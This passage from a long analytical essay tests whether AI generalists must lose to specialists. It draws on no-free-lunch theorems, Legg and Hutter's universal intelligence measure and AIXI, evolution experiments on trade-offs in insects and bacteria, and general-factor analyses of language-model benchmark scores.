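CE(p) is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct labels low probability, and ln C is the penalty for guessing. K(p) is the classifier's complexity, and c is a small constant. With a million labels of two kinds and a classifier of 10,000 bits, the penalty can be at most about 1% lower than for guessing. A classifier can fit noise well only if it is nearly as long as the list of labels.

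Real labels can be compressed more than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the data tables they tried, and of two standard collections of small photographs, to well below the length that random labels would need.

They then tested whether one kind of learner could handle data from unrelated fields. They used convolutional networks, which are designed for images on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and flight delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each column, so it was arbitrary which pixels were neighbours. The networks still predicted well, mostly because the solutions they found were simple.

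Language models are also biased towards simplicity. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and larger versions had a stronger bias. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences, so some of the bias comes from the design rather than the training data.

This is good evidence that one kind of learner can be useful in many fields, but it doesn't show that such a learner matches the best specialized method in each. A vision network can learn a lot from tabular data and still do worse than a method designed for it.

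Another experiment combined a small network that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on large datasets. With a penalty for relying on the large network, the combination did well on both kinds of dataset. But it contains two specialists, and running them takes computing resources. It is a simple version of the exception Goldfeder and colleagues allow for systems that specialise internally.

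A program can choose the right model for a problem using surprisingly little data, although people often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert has to choose the method. Goldblum and colleagues consider a program that chooses among 100 million models, far more than anyone would train, by testing them on 20,000 examples set aside for the purpose. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test.

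They conclude that the theorems have no direct relevance to building real models. That seems right about the theorems' uniform average over all possible problems, but the theorems also establish that learning requires some assumption about the world. Preferring simple patterns is one such assumption, and it doesn't make a system universal. Standard transformers, for instance, do a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

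Past data also can't prove that future problems will have patterns, a difficulty raised by the philosopher David Hume. But in a world without patterns, specialists and human beings would fail as badly as general AI.

### A score over all computable problems

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which Hoel contrasts with his own view, covers every computable problem without weighting them equally. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as follows:

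Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
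- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, measured on a particular universal computer called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of measuring performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Mathematics alone can't decide the matter,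 because the weights are an assumption about the world, much like giving 000 and 111 a probability of 0.4 each.

Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Hoel expects people to score low too, but the measure gives the simplest environments much more weight than the rest, and Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in those. They say it is hard to know how people would do in the others.

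AIXI gets the highest score. It is an ideal agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected future, but no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter's brief answer to the no-free-lunch objection is that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over environments, which their measure doesn't use. They leave open whether some other theorem might limit the scores of agents that a computer can run.

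Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if the measure gives later rewards less weight. An agent only has to look up AIXI's early moves in a stored table, since later rewards hardly count. In principle, this answers the objection by Goldfeder and colleagues that finite resources make a high score unattainable. However, the method is useless for engineering because the table would be impractically large and there is no general way to work out its contents.

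### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on its language, and for any environment, someone could design a language that describes it very briefly. Suppose that in one environment, an agent gets full reward forever if it starts by pressing the left button and no reward ever if it starts with the right. Leike and Hutter show that one can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight while every other environment keeps some. An agent that starts with the left button then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the right scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

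Changing the reference machine can reverse almost any ranking of agents. An AIXI agent that is perfect under one reference machine can score close to 0 under another, while a different agent scores close to 1. Under some reference machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour.

AIXI can perform badly if its reference machine is badly chosen. Leike and Hutter describe a version that predicts it will never get reward again if it departs from a fixed routine. It follows the routine as long as doing so brings reasonable reward. If the routine predicts only a third of the digits in a string of 0s and 1s correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing, and because it never departs from the routine, it never gets evidence that its prediction was wrong.

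A bad reference machine does less harm to a system that only makes predictions. Such a system makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter proved that if all computable environments count, every agent is on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no rival can match it everywhere and beat it somewhere. The frontier therefore can't replace weights as a way to choose between agents. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, some environment leads them to a point where they choose different actions, then rewards the agent forever and gives the rival nothing. Because of this "buddy environment", the rival can't match the agent everywhere.

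These results partly support Hoel's comparison between intelligence and fitness, because any overall ranking of agents depends on which problems are included and how much weight each gets. The single scale that Hoel calls deistic, with rocks at the bottom, isn't a mathematical fact, because a rock would rank near the top on some reference machines.

The no-free-lunch results are too strong to be much use for showing that AI has limits. They imply that no agent can beat a human being in every environment, but they imply the same about an agent that does nothing. Buddy environments also have no real counterpart in biology, since no habitat rewards an animal for starving. One agent can easily beat another at every problem on a shorter list, such as law, chess and chemistry.

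Leike and Hutter consider the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. It might not be enough to require that programs for an ordinary machine be easy to translate, because a machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine whenever it expects a score above 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run any ordinary program.

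### Hoel's looser principle

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel adds that the looser principle he prefers to the theorems applies more strongly as environments become more changeable and diverse. The three-item example partly supports this. When the two matching worlds together have 80% of the probability, the "same again" rule is right 87% of the time. Its accuracy drops to 67% when their share is 50%, and to chance when their share is 25%, which makes all eight worlds equally likely.

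However, problems can be diverse and still have patterns. Advertisement clicks, flight delays and photographs have little to do with one another, but they had enough in common for the same kind of network to learn from all of them.

According to Hoel's principle, every improvement brings a handicap somewhere else. This has been proved if the handicap can be at any conceivable problem, but such a handicap may have no practical importance. For example, a robot that has learned that dropped cups fall will do badly in a world where they rise. To show a serious limit on AI, Hoel needs the handicap to be at something people want done, and the theorems don't support that claim.

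The mathematics has exceptions even in evolution, where he thinks the principle applies most clearly. *Social Algorithms* cites a later result by Wolpert and Macready (2005) that some algorithms can do better than others when competitors evolve together.

### The worst-case cost of planning

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from the difficulty of planning doesn't depend on averages. They cite Tom Bylander's 1994 work on problems in which a list of yes-or-no facts describes the world and each action changes some of them. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a great many of them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving a stack of k discs from one peg to another takes 2ᵏ − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and 64 discs would take about 585 billion years at one move per second.

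Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve all such problems quickly, though nobody has proved it. Planning when the results of actions are uncertain is also very hard in the worst case.

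The no-free-lunch theorems limit what a learner can infer from data, however fast its computer is. The limit on planning applies even to someone who already knows all the rules. The planning limit is a better objection to a universal system because it still applies when the world has patterns.

But this argument concerns only the hardest cases. The full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs is far too long to carry out, yet a short rule gives each move. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is possible in practice.

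A general planner can exploit the structure of a particular domain, just as a specialist can, if it recognises what kind of problem it has. If it doesn't, it could run 100 specialised planners in turn, a step at a time, and stop as soon as one of them finds a plan. At worst, this would take about 100 times as long as running the fastest one alone. That is a real disadvantage of being general, and a company might not accept it, but it doesn't make a general planner impossible.

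### What follows for AI

The mathematics supports only one of the three conclusions people draw from the comparison with fitness, which is that no system can be the best at every possible problem. It does not support the claim that no system can outperform humans at everything humans do. Human brains are learners, so the theorems apply to them too. Averaged over every possible way of labelling unseen examples, people and lizards both do no better than chance. People still outperform lizards at law, chess and chemistry, so the theorems can't be what would stop a machine from outperforming people. Proving that humans must keep some advantage would require a theorem about the tasks people actually do, and none of these theorems specifically addresses those tasks.

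The remaining conclusion, that specialists will outcompete generalists, depends on how much computation each needs to train and run, which the no-free-lunch theorems leave out. They apply equally to a ten-line program and a network with a trillion adjustable values. The planning results do cover computation, but only in the worst case. On ordinary work, a general system might need 100 times as much computation to run as a specialist, or almost no more.

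## How strong trade-offs are among living things

Since the theorems don't show that an improvement must make anything that matters worse, Hoel's looser principle depends on evidence, and most of his evidence comes from evolution. Biologists have used insects, yeast and bacteria to test his claim in The Intrinsic Perspective that a helpful mutation will "often, perhaps always" be harmful in other environments. Their results support "often" in some settings but don't support "always".

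### Why so many insects are picky

Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012) write in *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* that every organism is a specialist to some extent. An insect that eats only one plant may tolerate a wide range of temperatures, so we have to say what it specialises in. Whether a species counts as a specialist also depends on which species it is compared with. The Colorado potato beetle attacks at least 20 kinds of plant, which makes it a generalist compared with its close relatives, each known to attack only one or two.

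The traditional explanation for pickiness is a genetic trade-off. Suppose any gene that helps a caterpillar live on oak makes it worse at living on willow. A population that lives only on oak will then accumulate genes suited to oak, while one that uses both trees will have a mixture that is ideal for neither.

Biologists can test this by raising siblings on different plants. If there is a trade-off, families that do well on one plant should do badly on another. In 1988, Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno suggested in an influential review that such trade-offs might be too rare to explain specialisation in general. Forister and colleagues report that later experiments supported this. The correlation between a family's success on one plant and its success on another is nearly always positive or close to zero, as if some families were more vigorous overall.

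Goldfeder and colleagues cite both reviews in their case for specialised AI. They take from Forister and colleagues the statement that a generalist never has the ideal combination of traits. But Forister and colleagues are describing the traditional assumption there, and in the next paragraph they explain that the evidence for it is poor. The ecological part of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker than the citations suggest.

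However, the insect experiments could have missed real trade-offs. Most had little statistical power, and many measured only young insects. A few genes that help insects on one plant but harm them on another could stop a population from becoming the best on both, yet these genes would be hard to detect among the other differences between families. Laboratory insects also have no predators. The Ecological Society of America's *Master-of-one caterpillars dodge bird predation* describes a study in which birds preferentially ate generalist caterpillars, perhaps because specialists are better at hiding on their own plants.

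Specialists can also evolve without any trade-off. An insect might start with a fitness score of 50 on each of two plants but live mostly on the first. Over many generations, mutations might raise its scores to 90 on the first plant and 70 on the second. A female that lays eggs only on the first plant would then leave more offspring than one that uses both, so selection would favour specialising on the first plant, even though the species has also become better at living on the second.

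Most of the family trees that Forister and colleagues review suggest that generalists have evolved from specialists, as well as the reverse. Specialists would rarely give rise to generalists if specialising always destroyed the ability to do anything else.

### How a trade-off can hide

People with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't also buy a car. The biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong described the same effect in animals in 1986. In their model, an animal acquires an amount T of some resource and divides it between two traits. If the first trait's share is B, it receives BT and the second receives (1 − B)T.

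Here are four invented animals that divide their food energy between eggs and fat:

| Animal | Total energy, T | Share for eggs, B | Energy for eggs | Energy for fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | 0.4 | 16 | 24 |
| X | 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 16 |
| Y | 120 | 0.4 | 48 | 72 |
| Z | 120 | 0.6 | 72 | 48 |

Every unit of energy that goes into eggs is unavailable for fat, so the trade-off is as strict as it could be. But the correlation between eggs and fat is about +0.67, because Y and Z found three times as much food as W and X. If all four had found 80 units and each had kept its own split between eggs and fat, the correlation would have been −1.

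When T and B vary independently, the covariance between the two traits, which has the same sign as their correlation, is:

b(1 − b)V(T) − V(B)(t² + V(T))

Here b is the average share, t is the average total, and V(T) and V(B) are the variances of the total and the share. The covariance is positive when animals differ a lot in how much they acquire and only a little in how they divide it. For the four animals in the table, the covariance is 400 − 80 = 320.

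The vigorous insect families may be like Y and Z. If so, the experiments don't show that trade-offs are absent. But even with a hidden trade-off, an animal with a bigger budget can beat another at everything, as Y beats W and X.

### Bacteria in cold and heat

Evolution experiments allow a more direct test, because biologists can freeze an ancestor and later compare its descendants with it. *Hunger Artists* explains that bacteria adapted to cold show evidence of a trade-off only if they do worse in heat than their ancestor did, not just worse in heat than in cold.

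In *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, Bennett and Lenski (2007) used 24 lines of the gut bacterium *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. Each line had spent 2,000 generations in one of four temperature regimes between 32°C and 42°C. Bennett and Lenski then kept every line at 20°C for another 2,000 generations and measured how its fitness had changed at 20°C and 40°C.

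Fitness at 20°C rose by about 12 percentage points on average, with a significant gain in 22 of the 24 lines. At 40°C it fell by an average of 9.4%, but only 15 lines lost a significant amount of fitness. Eight showed no significant loss, and one became significantly fitter at both temperatures. This last result was so unexpected that Bennett and Lenski repeated the measurement with twice as many trials, which confirmed it.

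The size of the gain at 20°C was unrelated to the size of the loss at 40°C (correlation 0.006), and the line that improved most at 20°C had no significant loss at 40°C. At least between these two temperatures, the results did not fit Levins's fixed total of fitness, which implies that a larger gain in one environment requires a larger loss elsewhere.

Hoel could reply that the lucky lines must have lost fitness in some environment that nobody tested, but such a loss might not matter.

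A larger experiment went in the opposite direction. Rodríguez-Verdugo, Carrillo-Cisneros and colleagues (2014), in *Different tradeoffs result from alternate genetic adaptations to a common environment*, studied 114 lines of *E. coli* that had evolved separately for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C. Their fitness at that temperature had risen by about 40% on average. But 56% of the lines were less fit than the ancestor at 20°C, and 31% were less fit at 37°C.

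All 114 lines could sustain themselves at 43°C, which the ancestor could not. About half could also still live at 18°C, the coldest temperature the ancestor tolerated, so their niche had widened. The others had gained tolerance to heat but lost some tolerance to cold.

The difference depended partly on which mutations the lines had acquired. Many had adapted through changes in the gene *rpoB*, and others mostly through changes in *rho*. At 18°C, ten of the 15 lines with one particular *rpoB* mutation died out, compared with one of the 14 lines with a particular *rho* mutation. When Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues put each mutation separately into the ancestor, the *rpoB* mutation reduced fitness at 18°C and the *rho* mutation had no detectable effect there. The trade-off therefore depended on how the bacteria had adapted to heat, but anyone who had seen only the *rpoB* lines might have concluded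 that it was unavoidable.

In some organisms the trade-off didn't appear. *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution* describes populations of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, that evolved for 4,000 generations at either 24°C or 37°C. All the populations grew faster than their ancestors at both temperatures. Growth at 24°C rose by 191% in the populations that evolved at 37°C, slightly more than the 187% in those that evolved at 24°C.

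The starting point probably explains much of this. The *E. coli* ancestor had already spent 2,000 generations in the laboratory, but the *Tetrahymena* came from recently wild stock. According to *Temperature affects the repeatability of evolution in the microbial eukaryote Tetrahymena thermophila*, the *Tetrahymena* spent the first 2,000 generations mostly adapting to general laboratory conditions, which helped at any temperature. The populations at 24°C began to adapt specifically to that temperature only later. We would expect this if the wild stock started well inside the Pareto frontier.

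Evolution can also produce a loss without a gain. *Constraints in temperature adaptation reinforce differences in thermal niche* reports that four lines of the soil bacterium *Bacillus mycoides* that had evolved at 30°C were no fitter at that temperature than their ancestor, but were less fit at 15°C. The paper treats this as evidence of a trade-off, though it is hard to see what the bacteria gained.

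### Bacteria that live on one sugar

Losses without a matching gain were important in the most famous experiment of this kind. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. After 20,000 generations, fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

Lenski's student Vaughn Cooper studied the bacteria's ability to use other foods and reported in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000) that their diets had narrowed. The mutations that improved growth on glucose might have damaged growth on other foods, which would be a trade-off. Or the unused abilities might have decayed through random mutations, because selection no longer removed those mutations.

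Three of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. If random decay were responsible, these "mutators" should have lost many more abilities than the rest, but Cooper found no significant difference. Most of the losses had also occurred early, while the bacteria were adapting fastest. He concluded that trade-offs were the more important cause, and he and Lenski published the result in *Nature* the same year.

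Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, concluded the opposite. Cooper had used a dye test that measures respiration. When Leiby and Marx repeated it, the evolved bacteria appeared to have become worse at using glucose, the one food on which they were known to have improved. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the test detected respiration even though the bacteria couldn't grow.

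So they measured growth directly. The table gives the number of cases in which a strain grew faster or slower on a food than its ancestor had.

| Generation and type of strain | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, ordinary mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000, mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000, ordinary mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000, mutators | 39 | 115 |

The strains with ordinary mutation rates had more gains than losses even after 50,000 generations on glucose. Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the dye test had shown widespread losses, so their sample should, if anything, have exaggerated the damage. Losses far outnumbered gains only in the mutators, and only late in the experiment, which is the pattern random decay would produce.

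A further test supported this explanation. Random mutations often make proteins unstable, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures. In 61 cases, a mutator could no longer grow on a food at all at 37°C. When Leiby and Marx cooled the bacteria to 30°C, growth returned in 35 of those cases.

It matters for Hoel's argument whether an organism lost an ability through decay or in exchange for another ability. A bacterium gains nothing when its unused abilities decay. If it had occasionally needed the foods it can no longer use, selection would have removed the damaging mutations, and there is no reason to think it would have been worse at using glucose. Decay explains why specialists are common without implying that a good generalist is impossible.

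Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted that the dye test was unreliable and that decay had turned the mutators into specialists, but still attributed the early losses to trade-offs. At the ancestor's mutation rate, only a handful of neutral mutations would have spread by then, and they were unlikely to have damaged the same abilities in separate populations.

One early loss fits his view well. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. In his thesis, Cooper found that bacteria with only this defect had a small advantage on glucose. The defect also arose unusually often, so both mutation and selection contributed to the loss.

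Leiby and Marx agree that some trade-offs exist, and say that only engineering individual mutations could establish the cause of each loss. They add that bacteria can split into specialists within tens or hundreds of generations when they have several foods at once or live in varied surroundings. Trade-offs seem to dominate in those conditions. Experiments in a flask with one sugar may therefore be a poor guide to habitats where organisms compete for several resources.

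It is hard to predict which abilities will suffer. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of *E. coli* to calculate how similar the processing of each food was to that of glucose, and this similarity didn't predict whether growth had improved or declined. Their result doesn't support the reasonable principle that similar tasks interfere with each other less than different ones do, which is the starting point of *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast*.

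### What changeable environments favour

Hoel says his principle applies more strongly in changeable, diverse environments. Biologists usually expect changeable environments to favour generalists, though in Levins's models they do so only when the trade-off is weak. Cooper's thesis lists constant environments among the conditions thought to favour specialists, because an organism that always meets the same conditions gains nothing from being able to handle others.

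Experiments give this some support. *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a meta-analysis, describes populations of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, that evolved under random daily changes between high and low temperatures. They became generalists that did at least as well as populations specialised in heat or cold. The bacterium *Serratia marcescens* gave similar results, and its generalists also coped better with new kinds of stress. But they became less virulent, so there was still a trade-off.

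Hoel's claim can be partly reconciled with this. The more varied the world is, the more contests a superorganism has to win, and the less likely it is that any organism could win them all. But in a varied, changeable world it is also a greater disadvantage to be good at only one thing, so an ordinary generalist can be more successful. This counts against Hoel's further claim that generalists will lose to specialists.

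### General intelligence in animals

The experiments on temperature and food are only indirect evidence about minds. A more direct test is whether animals that are good at one mental task tend to be bad at others. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found it consistent with a general factor in rodents and primates, like the one in human IQ tests.

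Burkart and her colleagues warned that nobody had yet shown that this factor is general intelligence. Critics have pointed out that a bold or hungry animal may do better on every test that offers food, however clever it is. Studies of chimpanzees have produced conflicting results on whether a general factor exists.

Mental abilities could compete for resources even if a general factor were well established. Van Noordwijk and de Jong's model applies here too, since animals with healthier brains could be better at everything while each brain still had to divide its resources. But a general factor would show that individuals differ more in their overall resources than in how they divide them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that being better at one kind of problem generally means being worse at the rest.

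Breeding experiments have found that animals bred for greater mental ability did worse in other parts of life. Guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer young, and fruit flies bred for better learning competed less well for scarce food as larvae. These are trade-offs between the brain and the body, so they provide little evidence on whether one mental skill must displace another.

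Insects provide better evidence of competition within the mind. Forister and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a small nervous system can attend to only a few cues at a time. An insect that has to recognise one plant should then choose more quickly and accurately than one that has to recognise ten, and in experiments specialists do make faster and better choices. The hypothesis also predicts that specialising most benefits animals with the least neural capacity. If so, the disadvantage of mental breadth should shrink as brains get larger.

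### Humans as a generalist species

Humans live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic with bodies that differ only slightly from place to place. They adapted to these places largely through culture, the skills and knowledge people learn from one another.

Individual intelligence is not always enough for people to survive in an unfamiliar environment. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate flour from nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

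Culture weakens the trade-off between habitats because people can change what they know without changing their genes. A polar bear's descendants would need many generations to adapt to a desert, but a baby born to Arctic seal hunters could grow up in a desert community and learn to find water there.

People still face a trade-off in how they spend their time. Someone who spends twenty years learning to hunt seals can't spend those years learning to live in a desert. Human groups partly overcome this by dividing the work, so the species is much more of a generalist than any of its members.

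## Whether AI systems lose one ability when they gain another

Living things sometimes, but not always, lose one ability when they gain another. Such trade-offs are easier to study in AI, because researchers have given hundreds of language models the same tests. The best models at mathematics also tend to do well at law and programming, which is the opposite of what we would expect if getting better at one kind of problem usually made a model worse at the rest. But some models are built with far bigger budgets than others, which could hide a trade-off.

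### A general factor in AI

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. To extract a general factor, they convert each score into how far the model is above or below the average for that benchmark. They then find the weighted sum of these converted scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. Its share of the variance measures how much of the table of scores a single number per model could reproduce.

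If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five unrelated benchmarks, the share is 20%, which is no more than one benchmark would account for alone. It rises to 60% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, and to 92% if the correlations are all 0.9.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a related method on 591 language models and 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% usually found in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find separate factors for reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge, but a statistical model with those factors didn't fit the data.

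The researchers qualified their comparison with people. Models don't get tired or anxious, so their scores are less noisy than people's. None of the tests covered spatial ability, so they had more in common with one another than the parts of a full IQ test do.

Newer analyses also find a strong general factor, though its size varies a lot. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, but it used much more varied benchmarks, from graduate-level science questions to operating a computer. The share depends heavily on how alike the benchmarks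 are, so we can't tell from these figures whether the factor is growing or shrinking.

Some researchers find more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also finds three, but different ones: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense about procedures, and resistance to popular misconceptions. Having several factors doesn't mean that abilities compete, because a model could improve at both arithmetic and common sense without either getting in the way of the other.

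All these samples leave out the systems that would most weaken the general factor. AlphaFold can't take a law exam, and a chess engine can't answer questions about biology, so neither appears in the data. Including them with scores of zero outside their own fields would lower the correlations. The general factor therefore describes language models trained to do many things, and it doesn't show whether narrower systems would do better at particular tasks.

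### The Epoch index and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one score, based on all the benchmarks it has taken. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from educational testing:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%.
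- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models that are close to that level.

Epoch estimates all these values together from the available results. Because the estimates include each benchmark's difficulty, models don't have to be tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with an index of 140 should get about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an index of 150 should get about 59% and 72%.

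The formula cannot represent trade-offs, because a higher C raises the expected score on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the framework and uses it to put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale and follow progress over time. The evidence is how well the formula fits, and Epoch AI found that one number per model predicted the actual scores very well. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain.

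Epoch also looked at the variation that the general factor didn't explain. The second principal component gave positive weights to tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as office work or operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five that scored lowest were from OpenAI.

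The apparent trade-off between agentic work and mathematics is partly a product of the method. The second component's weights have to be unrelated to the first's, and since the first's were all positive, some of the second's had to be negative. The method doesn't determine which ones, so the contrast reveals something about how the models differ, although it was only borderline significant.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because developers work on all of them. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics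 without extra investment.

In a contingent world, every improvement costs money, and a dollar spent on better programming data can't also buy mathematics data. This resembles the trade-off in Levins's model, where total fitness is fixed, but here the limit is the developer's budget. A model trained on both kinds of data need not be worse at either subject, and a company with more money can pay for both.

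The gap in mathematics has since narrowed. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index would suggest, but in mathematics Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general index, closer than earlier Claude models had been. If skill at programming displaced skill at mathematics, the gap should have persisted, unless greater resources allowed the models to improve at both.

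These comparisons are relative to other models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and programming scores are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A Claude model with a low mathematics score may therefore be much better at mathematics than its predecessor but have improved less than its rivals.

The leading models of September 2026 were uneven too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Later that month, ASCII.jp reported that Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5.5 surpassed Astra in some areas. The ranking therefore changes with the benchmark, but this doesn't show that a developer had to give up one strength to get another, since a model may be weaker in one area for reasons unrelated to its strength elsewhere.

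### What bigger budgets can hide

Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods than older ones. Like the animals that found more food, they can be better at everything even if each had to divide limited resources among its abilities.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a language model's size. When he used a statistical model in which size influences a few capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. His model also fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after he adjusted for the number of values each had to estimate. Ilić and Gignac had found a weaker link, a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

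Size may matter less among the most advanced models. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that release date was the variable to control for among these models, and that computing power added little once date was controlled for. Newer models may be better partly because developers have found better data and methods. If so, a fair test for trade-offs would have to hold data and methods fixed as well as size. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that of two models with 70 billion parameters, one may excel at writing code and the other at dialogue or reasoning. A trade-off would produce this difference, but so would one company having better programming data and the other having better conversation data.

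Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by measuring how far each model's benchmark scores were above or below those expected from its release date. All ten correlations between his five benchmarks were still positive, but their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the general factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that scored higher than expected on one benchmark usually did so on the others. This is some evidence against severe trade-offs, though models released in the same month can still have very different budgets.

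Krakauer also reports what he considers direct evidence of trade-offs. When he removed the general factor itself, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. But this method produces negative correlations even when abilities don't compete. Suppose a teacher subtracts each student's average mark from that student's marks in five exams. The five remainders must add up to zero, so a student who scores above their own average in one exam must score below it in another. If the remainders vary about equally in each exam, their correlations will average about −1/4. Krakauer's general factor gave his five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so −0.24 is roughly what we'd expect without any trade-off.

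Individual pairs of benchmarks could still be informative. The most negative correlation, −0.80, was between a benchmark of school-level word problems and one of graduate-level science questions. But when Krakauer removed only the trend over time, the same pair had a correlation of +0.47, meaning that models that scored well for their time on one benchmark usually did so on the other.

Krakauer also thinks models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. He may be right, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Scores near a benchmark's maximum also differ very little, so correlations among recent models can drop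 simply because the tests have become too easy.

### Training one model on several things

Experiments in which researchers train the models themselves give better evidence, since they can keep the size the same and change only the tasks.

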